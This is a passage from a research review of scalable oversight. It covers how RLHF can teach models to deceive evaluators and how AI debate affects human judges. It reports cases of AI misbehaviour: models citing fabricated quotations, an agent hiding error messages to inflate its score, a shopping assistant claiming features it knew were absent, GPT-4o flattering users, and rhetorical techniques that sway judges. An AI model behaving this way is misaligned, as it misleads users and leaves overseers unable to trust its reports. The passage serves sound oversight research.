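Their objections to the programming experiment are weaker. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun the experiment with these problems fixed, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if the problems explained most of the effect.

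### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately made the reward flawed but had not intended the deception, since they neither instructed the model to deceive nor trained it on deceptive examples. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, much as debate experiments hide the story from the judge. They added that training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

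The point about intent is fair. Any reward based on human approval has flaws, and using one doesn't mean a developer intends to train a deceiver. The argument about realism is less convincing. A person with three minutes and the passage can look up at least one quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do. In the debate experiments that the reply cites, software also marked which quotations were genuine, a safeguard that this reward model lacked. And the shortened passage limited the model's own ability to find the right answer, so it isn't evidence about the limits of evaluators.

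The human results are still valid for those particular models. People who had the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers after RLHF, and nobody had told the model to fool them. The experiment shows that RLHF can have this effect when the model lacks the information to answer correctly and the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't show how often this happens when neither limitation applies, so the 24-point increase is not an estimate for commercial models. The critique applies less to the programming result, but that result comes from ten evaluators.

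Real models sometimes face questions they cannot answer. A well-designed RLHF system would let them say so and reward them for it. The QuALITY experiment instead required the model to choose one of the two answers and defend it.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Hiding the story from the reward model is an extreme case of a common problem. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands or read dozens of web pages, while the evaluator sees only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF mathematically under these conditions.

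Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value and $O(s)$ the part that the evaluator sees. From this the evaluator forms a belief $B$ about what may have happened and judges accordingly. With unlimited labels, RLHF learns the apparent value:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

In other words, it learns to value whatever makes the evaluator believe that things went well.

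Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. With invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −5, and doing nothing 0. Hiding errors subtracts another 1 because it makes later faults harder to trace. The installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator sees only a log. If the log shows a success, the evaluator assumes that nothing was hidden. If the log is empty, the agent either did nothing or hid a failure, and the evaluator has to guess which.

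| The agent's choice | True average value | Apparent value if the evaluator suspects a hidden failure 10% of the time | Apparent value if the evaluator suspects it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

The best choice is to install the software and show any errors, but a trusting evaluator gives a much higher score for hiding them. With these numbers, showing errors scores higher only if the evaluator assumes a hidden failure more than 83% of the time.

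In a second example, successful installations normally leave no message, so a suspicious evaluator assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to prove that it did the work by producing long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation.

They prove that RLHF must produce at least one of these when evaluators see only part of what happened, unless the best policy in truth also looks best to the evaluator or the other way round. The proof relies on a simple identity. Write $J$ for a policy's true average value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its apparent average value, and $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ for the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates it. Then

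$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the gap between them grows. This can happen only if overestimation increases or underestimation decreases.

For outputs that are simply right or wrong, the approval rate minus the share of correct outputs equals the share that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are correct but rejected. In the invented example of 100 outputs near the start of this report, approval rose from 60% to 75% while correctness stayed at 60%. Wrong but accepted outputs rose from 12 to 24, and correct but rejected outputs fell from 12 to 9. Approval can also outpace correctness harmlessly, if evaluators merely stop rejecting correct answers. The results of Wen and colleagues matter because evaluators accepted wrong answers more often.

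The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect. It assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and evaluators who don't learn how the model tends to behave. If evaluators knew the model's behaviour exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be the same. Real evaluators fall between these extremes, since they may come to distrust empty logs after finding a few hidden failures.

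One remedy is to model what evaluators believe and correct for it. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF never learned the best policy, while a corrected version learned it in three, one of them by luck. But the correction requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs. Even with that knowledge, if two events always leave the same log, no amount of labelling can show how much better one is than the other.

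### Feedback after the outcome

Another remedy is to ask for feedback later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate advice straight away are rating their own prediction of how it will turn out, which the adviser can distort. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving feedback. The adviser gains nothing from raising false hopes, because its words to the user do not affect the simulated facts.

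The researchers' main test is set in an online shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks an AI assistant about three options. Only the assistant can see the product details. An AI judge played the customer and supplied all the feedback for training, so the version the researchers call RLHF learned from simulated human approval.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how the same training affected the assistant's honesty. They focused on the cheapest product and varied what the assistant knew about the feature the user wanted.

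| What the assistant knew about the feature | Said the product had it, before training | Said the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

This result adds evidence that was missing from the dispute over QuALITY. The assistant had the product details and still contradicted them two times out of three, whereas a model that has seen only a tenth of a story cannot be expected to answer correctly. The researchers also estimated the assistant's internal beliefs, and training seemed to have changed what it claimed more than what it believed. Evidently, giving a model the facts is not enough to keep it honest when the source of the feedback cannot check its claims. In the repaired QuALITY run, the reward model could check them, and accuracy improved.

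Statements that were true but misleading became 57.8 points more common in the shop, but only 7.9 points more common on a broader set of advice tasks. An AI judge counted these statements. It usually agreed with the human majority, but people agreed very little with one another about what counts as misleading.

Liang and colleagues then tested the shopping assistants on 200 people. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return the product. The true value of a purchase was −1 if the product lacked the required feature and up to 1 if it was the cheapest suitable option. Buying nothing had a value of 0.

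| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were as satisfied with the honest assistant as with the other one, even though the other's average customer would have been better off buying nothing. A developer who collected ratings at that point would have seen no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

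The study compared two trained assistants but not the untrained model, so the evidence that training on immediate feedback made matters worse comes from simulations. The shop also suits hindsight, because the outcome arrives at once and is easy to verify. A simulated outcome would be much less reliable for medical or legal advice, where even experts may not know how a decision will turn out. Hindsight also helps only if the outcome exposes the error, and a program that fails on rare inputs may run well for months.

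### Feedback from users

All these experiments use small models in artificial settings. The best-known commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

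The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment is that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

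Paid evaluators usually follow written guidelines to judge answers to other people's questions, whereas users rate answers about their own work, health or relationships and may have a stake in being told they are right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the answers, because they may believe the mistakes in their prompts. Shapira and colleagues did not test this, but it fits the finding that Chatbot Arena voters, who judge answers to their own questions, favoured agreement most when they were wrong.

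The GPT-4o case supports the conjecture only weakly. OpenAI doesn't say how much of its primary reward signal came from paid evaluators, and it lists correctness, safety and compliance with its own rules among the things it rewards. The case is also poor evidence about the kind of error Wen and colleagues studied. OpenAI reported no false positive rate, and flattery is easier to notice than a subtle bug. OpenAI had recognised the problem from user feedback and other signals within two days of the full release.

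The problem was less clear before the release. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and it did well on standard automated tests. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive response from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This resembles hindsight feedback, but chatbot users often never learn whether the advice they received was good. A user who leaves a job because ChatGPT praised a poor business plan may find out within a year that the plan was poor, but one who picks up a false belief about history may stay satisfied indefinitely.

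## Do people judge more accurately when two AIs argue?

In the RLHF experiments, a single model presented its case unchallenged. Debate adds an opponent that wins by challenging that case. Two experiments with human judges in 2022 found no benefit, while later ones mostly found judges about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. The results differ in large part because the experiments differed in what judges could read for themselves and what researchers compared debate with.

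### Short debates about a story the judge could open

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used people in place of AI debaters. Fourteen freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for assigned answers to questions from QuALITY. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned ten cents if it was correct and fifty cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

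The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question. They could always open the story but didn't have time to read it all. On some questions they had only the story, on others they also had the extracts for both answers, and on the rest they had the story, the extracts and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy for three groups of questions, divided by how the wrong answer was selected. In every group, judges were most accurate with the extracts and no arguments. Across the groups, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with extracts, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with extracts and arguments.

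Judges may have barely read the arguments. The median judge took 57 seconds with arguments and 54 seconds without them. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. The arguments still had some influence. Every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, even though arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones.

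The two writers had worked independently, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired professional writers to add a rebuttal to each argument. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, had five minutes per judgement and could again open the story. After the rebuttals, they chose correctly 72.2% of the time when they could read the arguments and 74.8% when they had only the extracts. They declined to answer in 7% to 8% of cases. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the rates of correct choices were 64.7% and 66.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

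In both experiments, the comparison group already had evidence selected by each side, so the results suggest that the writers' prose added nothing to that evidence. They don't suggest that hearing from two sides is useless, since adding extracts from both sides raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points in the first experiment. The judges could also consult the story, whereas someone supervising a more knowledgeable AI may have no such option.

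### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues took the story away from the judge. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, among them twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. The judge could question the debaters after each round and decided when to stop. The researchers ranked judges by their average score:

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

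Here $p$ is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice would score −0.25 if they ended 90% sure of the correct answer, and −3.42 if they ended 90% sure of the wrong one. The best policy is to report one's real confidence and stop once another round is unlikely to change it much.

The researchers ran both debate and consultancy with human experts and with a version of GPT-4. People judged in every case.

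| | Cases | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.04$). Judges of debates saw less of the story than judges of consultancies (3.5% against 5.8%), so reading more of it doesn't explain their higher accuracy. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. A consultant has no opponent to test their claims, so the judge keeps asking for quotations.

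With GPT-4, debate had no advantage, partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. About 35% of the text it quoted had appeared earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% for the human debaters.

The researchers read all the human debates and consultancies in which the judge chose wrongly. In 52% of these consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could refute a lie. The researchers blamed rhetoric and style in only 8% of the debates, or about two. That is encouraging, but the count may miss some cases, because a judge who has been swayed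 may not realise it or leave any sign of it in the transcript.

The comparison between debate and consultancy was not fully controlled. Debates began in February 2023 but consultancies did not start until June, and the participants changed over those months. Judges learned the correct answer after every case, so their extra practice should, if anything, have helped the later consultancies.

### AI debaters and verified quotes

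Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also hid QuALITY stories from the judge, and used two copies of GPT-4-Turbo as debaters. Debates and consultancies had three rounds, and debaters could use up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300.

Their quotation system worked as follows:

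1. A debater marks a passage in its argument as a quotation.
2. Software searches the story for exactly the same words.
3. If it finds them, the judge sees the passage labelled as verified. Otherwise the label says unverified.
4. The instructions tell the judge to trust only verified quotations.

Verifying quotations prevents a debater from passing off invented evidence as genuine, as the model in Wen and colleagues' QuALITY experiment did. But a verified quotation can still mislead if the debater takes it out of context. In a debate, the opponent has the same story and can quote the next sentence, but a consultancy has no opponent to do this.

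The researchers recruited 30 judges and gave them several weeks of practice. They kept 21, selected for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. In the final test of 47 questions and 953 judgements, judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% accurate with consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were 60% accurate, but on a different set of 24 questions. The ten-point gain over consultancy is therefore more reliable than the 28-point gain over unaided judges.

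Judges were equally accurate whether or not the debate allowed them to ask questions. More confident verdicts were more often correct. In debates without questions, discarding every verdict with less than 75% confidence would have left 65% of verdicts and raised accuracy to 94%.

The errors resembled those in the earlier experiment with human debaters. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. Of the 16 judges who completed a survey, 13 said they mostly relied on quotations.

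Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations mattered only with an AI judge. The judge was less accurate when debaters could not quote the story. It was most accurate when they could only quote, because adding arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. This fits the 2022 results, in which people did slightly better with extracts alone. The researchers say their findings apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, the dishonest side could invent a different plot, and a judge who had never seen the story could not tell which version was real.

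### Why more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts

To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, estimated which version would best convince a judge, and the debater used that one. The selection did not depend on whether the answer was correct, and both debaters benefited from it.

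The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player's rating depends on wins and losses against other players. They gave each model one rating for defending correct answers, $E_C$, and another for defending wrong ones, $E_W$. The probability that the correct side wins is then

$$P(\text{correct side wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_W - E_C)/400}}$$

As in the Bradley-Terry model, the win rate depends only on the difference in persuasiveness between the two sides. If the correct side is 100 points ahead, it wins 64% of the time. Making both sides 100 points more persuasive doesn't change that rate. But if selection raises the correct side by 200 points and the wrong side by 100, the lead grows to 200 points and the correct side wins 76% of the time.

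In debates decided by AI judges, the correct side's lead grew as models became more persuasive, so accuracy rose. This is probably because the story often contains a passage that settles the question. A more capable debater is better at finding that passage, while its opponent still has to explain it away. The more persuasive debaters did use more and longer verified quotations. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones, and AI judges became less accurate.

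There is less evidence from people. In a separate experiment with 519 judgements, human judges were less accurate with two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. But these models may also have been worse at understanding the story, so the result shows that people judge better when the debaters are more capable, but doesn't show that more persuasive writing helps them. Human accuracy was also very similar with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though AI judges had rated Claude 2.1 much more persuasive, so people and AI judges seem to find different things convincing.

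### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject judges already had opinions about. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judge assessed several claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as one about whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Judges gave an answer, read three rounds of debate or consultancy by GPT-4o, and answered again. They could question the AI, which had relevant sources to cite. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

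Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Readers can also use the published breakdown to calculate how often judges ended up agreeing with their consultant.

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Accuracy before and after consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
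| Correct consultants believed | 86% | 82% |
| Wrong consultants believed (false positive rate) | 71% | 53% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, which is the study's best-known result. Debate itself improved their accuracy by only 6.9 points, and much of the remaining difference arose because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was 4.7 points and not statistically significant ($p = 0.2$). A model that allowed for each person judging several claims gave no significant evidence that debate's benefit depended on the judge's views ($p = 0.13$).

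The two groups of judges were about equally accurate before they read anything, so their general views made little difference to their accuracy on these claims. Someone can believe in masks without knowing how cloth compares with surgical material. The experiment shows that debate can help people with strong views on a subject, but it is a weaker test of whether debate can overcome a bias about the claim itself.

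Debate corrected judges' mistakes less often when they were confident in their first answer. It led 61.5% of judges to the correct answer when they had started out wrong with a confidence of 40% or less, but only 33.3% when their confidence was above 70%. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of these confident mistakes, though the difference from debate could easily be chance.

Debate's clearer advantage was in keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Among judges who started out confident and right, 13.1% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 26.7% after a consultancy. A dishonest consultant argues for the wrong answer unopposed, whereas in a debate the other AI defends the correct one.

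### Scientific claims without a hidden text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) relied on the model Claude Opus 4.5 knowing more than members of the public about ten subjects, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets, instead of giving the debaters a source that the judge couldn't see. The study covers 507 human decisions across all its conditions, including those with panels of several judges. In the conditions with one judge, each person read a single debate or consultancy.

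A judge first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft, and then between two more specific ones. The correct specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so restricted an existing market. The wrong one was that the country funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. After reading three rounds of argument, most judges answered the specific question again, but one group answered a different question about the same general subject, to test whether anything they had learned carried over.

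| | Debate, same question | Debate, related question | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 89 | 80 |
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 50.6% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 53% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 57% | 73% |

The debate group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement ($p = 0.028$), but it had started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the group had ignored the debate and guessed at random, its accuracy would still have risen by about nine points.

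After the debates, 19 of the 54 judges who started out wrong had switched to the correct answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right had switched away from it. Judges switching at random would have dropped right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the debates must have given them some useful information. But with only 92 judges, the margin of error on their final accuracy of 57.6% is about ten points either way, so it isn't clearly better than guessing.

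The comparison with consultancy is also uncertain, because the consultancy group started ten points higher. The debate group finished nine points higher, and a rough calculation suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four. Debate looks better when we compare the groups' changes in accuracy, which differed by 19 points. A gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a hundred, but ten of the 19 points come from the debate group's lower starting accuracy.

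In consultancy, the consultants changed judges' minds about equally often in both directions. Of the 41 judges who started out right, 18 switched to the wrong answer, and of the 39 who started out wrong, 16 switched to the right one. Accuracy didn't improve, but the judges' average confidence rose by 16 points, more than it did after debate.

Final accuracy on the related questions was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues take the similarity between this result and the one for the original questions as a sign that the benefit carried over. But two uncertain results can look alike even when the true effects are quite different, so it remains unclear whether people learned anything they could apply to a new question.

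The judges' general beliefs mattered more here than in the COVID-19 study. Debate raised accuracy on the specific question from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with the correct general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the wrong one. Most judges in the second group still chose the wrong answer after reading the debate. Neither increase was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

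The wrong answers may also have been unusually easy to expose, because the researchers required debaters to keep to the general position behind their statement. In the supersonic example, the honest debater mentioned Concorde, a supersonic airliner, and its opponent had to maintain that commercial supersonic aircraft did not functionally exist. An error about one detail of aviation policy would have been harder to expose. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

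### What an opponent adds

The table compares final accuracy in these experiments. Each difference is accuracy with debate minus accuracy in the comparison condition.

| Experiment | What judges could consult besides the debate | Evidence in the arguments | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | The story, for 90 seconds | Genuine extracts | Extracts from both sides | −2 to −5 points |
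| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | The story, for five minutes | Genuine extracts | Extracts from both sides | −3 points |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Nothing | Verified quotations | Consultancy | +10 points |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Nothing | Verified quotations | Consultancy | −2 points |
| Khan and colleagues | Nothing | Verified quotations | Consultancy | +10 points |
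| Rahman and colleagues | Their own knowledge | Cited sources | Consultancy | +10 points |
| Carro and colleagues | Their own knowledge | The model's own knowledge | Consultancy | +9 points |

All the positive results come from comparing debate with a single adviser. In the two 2022 experiments that found no benefit from arguments, the comparison group already had evidence from both sides. Both sets of results would make sense if judges benefit mainly from seeing the evidence that each side would prefer to leave out. The error analyses support this explanation, since the most common problem in consultancy in both hidden-story studies was that the consultant withheld evidence.

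An opponent helps only if it finds that evidence and presents it. In 2023, GPT-4 had the whole story, but judges were no more accurate when it debated than when it acted as a consultant, partly because it kept repeating quotations. A few months later, Khan and colleagues used a newer model, selected its arguments carefully, and found that judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

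Judges in the hidden-story experiments reached 84% and 88% accuracy, compared with 70% for claims about COVID-19 and 58% for claims about science and technology. Verified quotations probably explain much of this difference. But the tasks also differed, and a comprehension question with a decisive sentence somewhere in the text may be easier to settle. None of these studies tested how much verification contributes by giving human judges the same debates with and without it.

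The opposing debaters were also roughly equal in skill. The AI debates used two copies of the same model, and the human debaters came from one small group and argued for both correct and wrong answers. Any advantage from a fluent style would largely have cancelled out, so we can learn little from these experiments about what happens when the side with the wrong answer argues better.

The comparison with consultancy also favours debate, because the consultant is wrong half the time. In the COVID-19 study, judges accepted 84% of correct consultants and rejected 37% of wrong ones. If a consultant were right with probability $q$ and judges responded at the same rates, their accuracy would be

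$$A = 0.84q + 0.37(1 - q)$$

This reaches 70%, the accuracy judges achieved with debate, when $q$ is about 0.7. With a single adviser that was right 90% of the time, judges would do better, at about 79%. Debate is therefore most valuable when an AI is often wrong or dishonest, or when nobody knows how often it is. If developers already know that a model is usually right, adding an opponent to argue for the other answer could make its users less accurate.

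## Can rhetoric alone change the verdict in a debate?

Liu and colleagues generated debates about who was guilty in a detective story, then gave one side a rhetorical advantage by rewriting its speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They left the other side's speeches unchanged. The rewritten side was right in half of the debates.

### Four stories and four techniques

The stories concern a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. They come from a website where readers vote on the suspects, and the innocent suspect in each debate was the one those readers had found most suspicious. Judges saw the debate but not the story. Each side retold the facts that suited it, accused a suspect, and then rebutted the other side's accusation.

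For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 altered ones (four techniques, two sides, two versions), which makes 68 debates in all. The alterations affected only the accusation and the rebuttal:

- Anchoring: the side picks one interpretation of the opening facts and keeps returning to it as the standard for weighing everything else.
- Fallacies: the side relies on one of seven common errors of reasoning. A false dilemma, for example, might insist that either the defendant was at the scene or the witness invented the whole encounter.
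- Jargon: the side restates ordinary facts in legal or technical terms, so that a witness's mistake about the time becomes a "localized temporal inconsistency".
- Extra length: the side adds a second reason, with its own supporting facts.

Each judge read one debate and earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for choosing the side that accused the culprit. The researchers recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. That left 369 judges, of whom 72 read the plain debates and 297 read the altered ones.

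### The size of the shift

On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimate comes from a logistic regression, which uses the same function $\sigma$ as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{judge chooses the first speaker}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta X)$$

$X$ is $+1$ if the first speaker uses the technique, $-1$ if the second speaker does, and 0 in a plain debate. The constant $\alpha$ measures how much judges favour the first speaker in a plain debate, and $\beta$ measures how much the technique shifts judges towards the speaker who uses it.

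The fitted values are $\alpha = 0.448$ and $\beta = 0.366$. The model predicts that the first speaker wins $\sigma(0.814)$, or 69.3% of the time, when using the technique, and $\sigma(0.082)$, or 52.0%, when the opponent uses it. Switching which side uses the technique therefore changes the first speaker's predicted win rate by about 17 points. The average gain for the side using it is half of that, 8.6 points.

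The conversion is simpler if judges have no initial lean. Then $\alpha$ is zero, each side of a plain debate wins half the time, and a gain of 8.6 points means that $\sigma(\beta) = 0.586$. Solving for the coefficient gives

$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.586}{0.414} \approx 0.35$$

The fitted coefficient is slightly larger because judges did lean towards the first speaker, and the curve of $\sigma$ is flatter away from 50%.

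| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| First speaker uses a technique | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Second speaker uses a technique | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The model assumes that rhetoric helps both speakers, but compared with the plain debates, the techniques gained the second speaker 21 points and the first speaker nothing. This could be chance, since with 72 judges the true figure for plain debates could be anywhere from about 60% to 81%. It could also mean that rhetoric mainly helps a side that would otherwise lose. Either way, the 8.6-point average is unaffected, because it comes from comparing the two kinds of altered debate.

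Average accuracy does not show the effect, because judges were right 51% of the time in the plain debates and 52% in the altered ones. But the published counts imply that they were right about 60% of the time when the correct side used a technique and about 43% when the wrong side did.

Being right gave debaters little advantage. Across all 369 verdicts, the side accusing the culprit won 52% of the time. On these stories, using one of the techniques would have helped a debater more than having the correct answer. This may be because the innocent suspects were plausible and judges had no source to check. The techniques might shift verdicts less where judges can verify more.

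### How much of the effect is rhetoric

Liu and colleagues also estimated the effect of each technique separately.

| Technique | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect, and the differences between techniques could easily be due to chance. With about 75 judges for each technique, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect.

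Some of the four techniques are more purely rhetorical than others. Extra length adds a real second reason, so a judge who responds to it may be weighing evidence sensibly. The simple average of the other three techniques is still 7.8 points, so that second reason doesn't account for most of the result. A fallacy changes the reasoning as well as the wording. Only jargon changes vocabulary alone, and its interval includes zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a side can win votes without a better-supported case, but it doesn't establish that impressive wording is enough.

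The researchers' selection of debates probably made the effect larger. They showed each altered debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and ordinary jargon or padding might have less effect. But a debater trying to win would also discard arguments that don't work, as Khan and colleagues' debaters did.

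The altered side also had an unusually passive opponent. To keep everything else constant, the researchers reused the opponent's original speeches, which respond to a fixed summary of the accusation and not to its wording. A real opponent could point out that a dilemma is false or translate the jargon into plain English. The experiment leaves out such challenges, which are the main reason to expect debate to work. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when both sides use the techniques, as they might if both had trained against the same judges.

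Liu and colleagues told the models which techniques to use. Their results show that people are susceptible to these techniques, but not that models would discover them through training.

### Whether judges notice

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether either side had argued in a biased way, meaning that its style or reasoning might improperly influence a judge. In the altered debates, 55% reported some bias, but so did 49% in the plain debates, where the researchers had added none. Only 88 of the 297 judges of altered debates (30%) correctly identified the altered side, and 11% identified the technique as well. Among judges of debates altered with extra length, 21% identified both the side and the technique, compared with about 8% for each of the other techniques.

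Judges who identified the altered side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest ($p = 0.014$). Noticing the rhetoric may have made them less likely to be swayed, but judges were questioned only after the verdict, and those who had just voted against a side may have been readier to call it biased. To find out which came first, researchers would have to ask some judges before they vote, although the question might make them more suspicious.

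Judges who identified the altered side were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. Simply marking down the side that used rhetoric would produce about this result, because that side was right half the time. A warning about manipulative language could therefore reduce the influence of rhetoric without making verdicts more accurate, unless it also helped judges assess the evidence.

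People who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others, and judges who were familiar with a technique sided with the debater using it as often as those who weren't. Those who said they knew detective stories well were right less often than those who didn't (42% against 58%), though this was one of several comparisons and barely significant. The most confident judges were right less than half the time. Confidence predicted accuracy better among Khan and colleagues' judges, who had weeks of practice and verified quotations.

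The judges' written explanations seem more informative. The researchers analysed 242 of them. Judges were right 77% of the time in the 56 cases where they relied mainly on physical evidence, and 46% of the time when they relied on anything else, such as a suspect's opportunity or suspicious behaviour.

Most of this difference comes from the necklace story. The thief was a guest whose pointed heels would have left marks in the bedroom carpet, while the innocent suspect was a colonel with large coat pockets. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback story, the judges who cited physical evidence were right slightly less often than the others (63% against 76%), and in the remaining two stories almost nobody cited it. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help only where such evidence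 settles the case.

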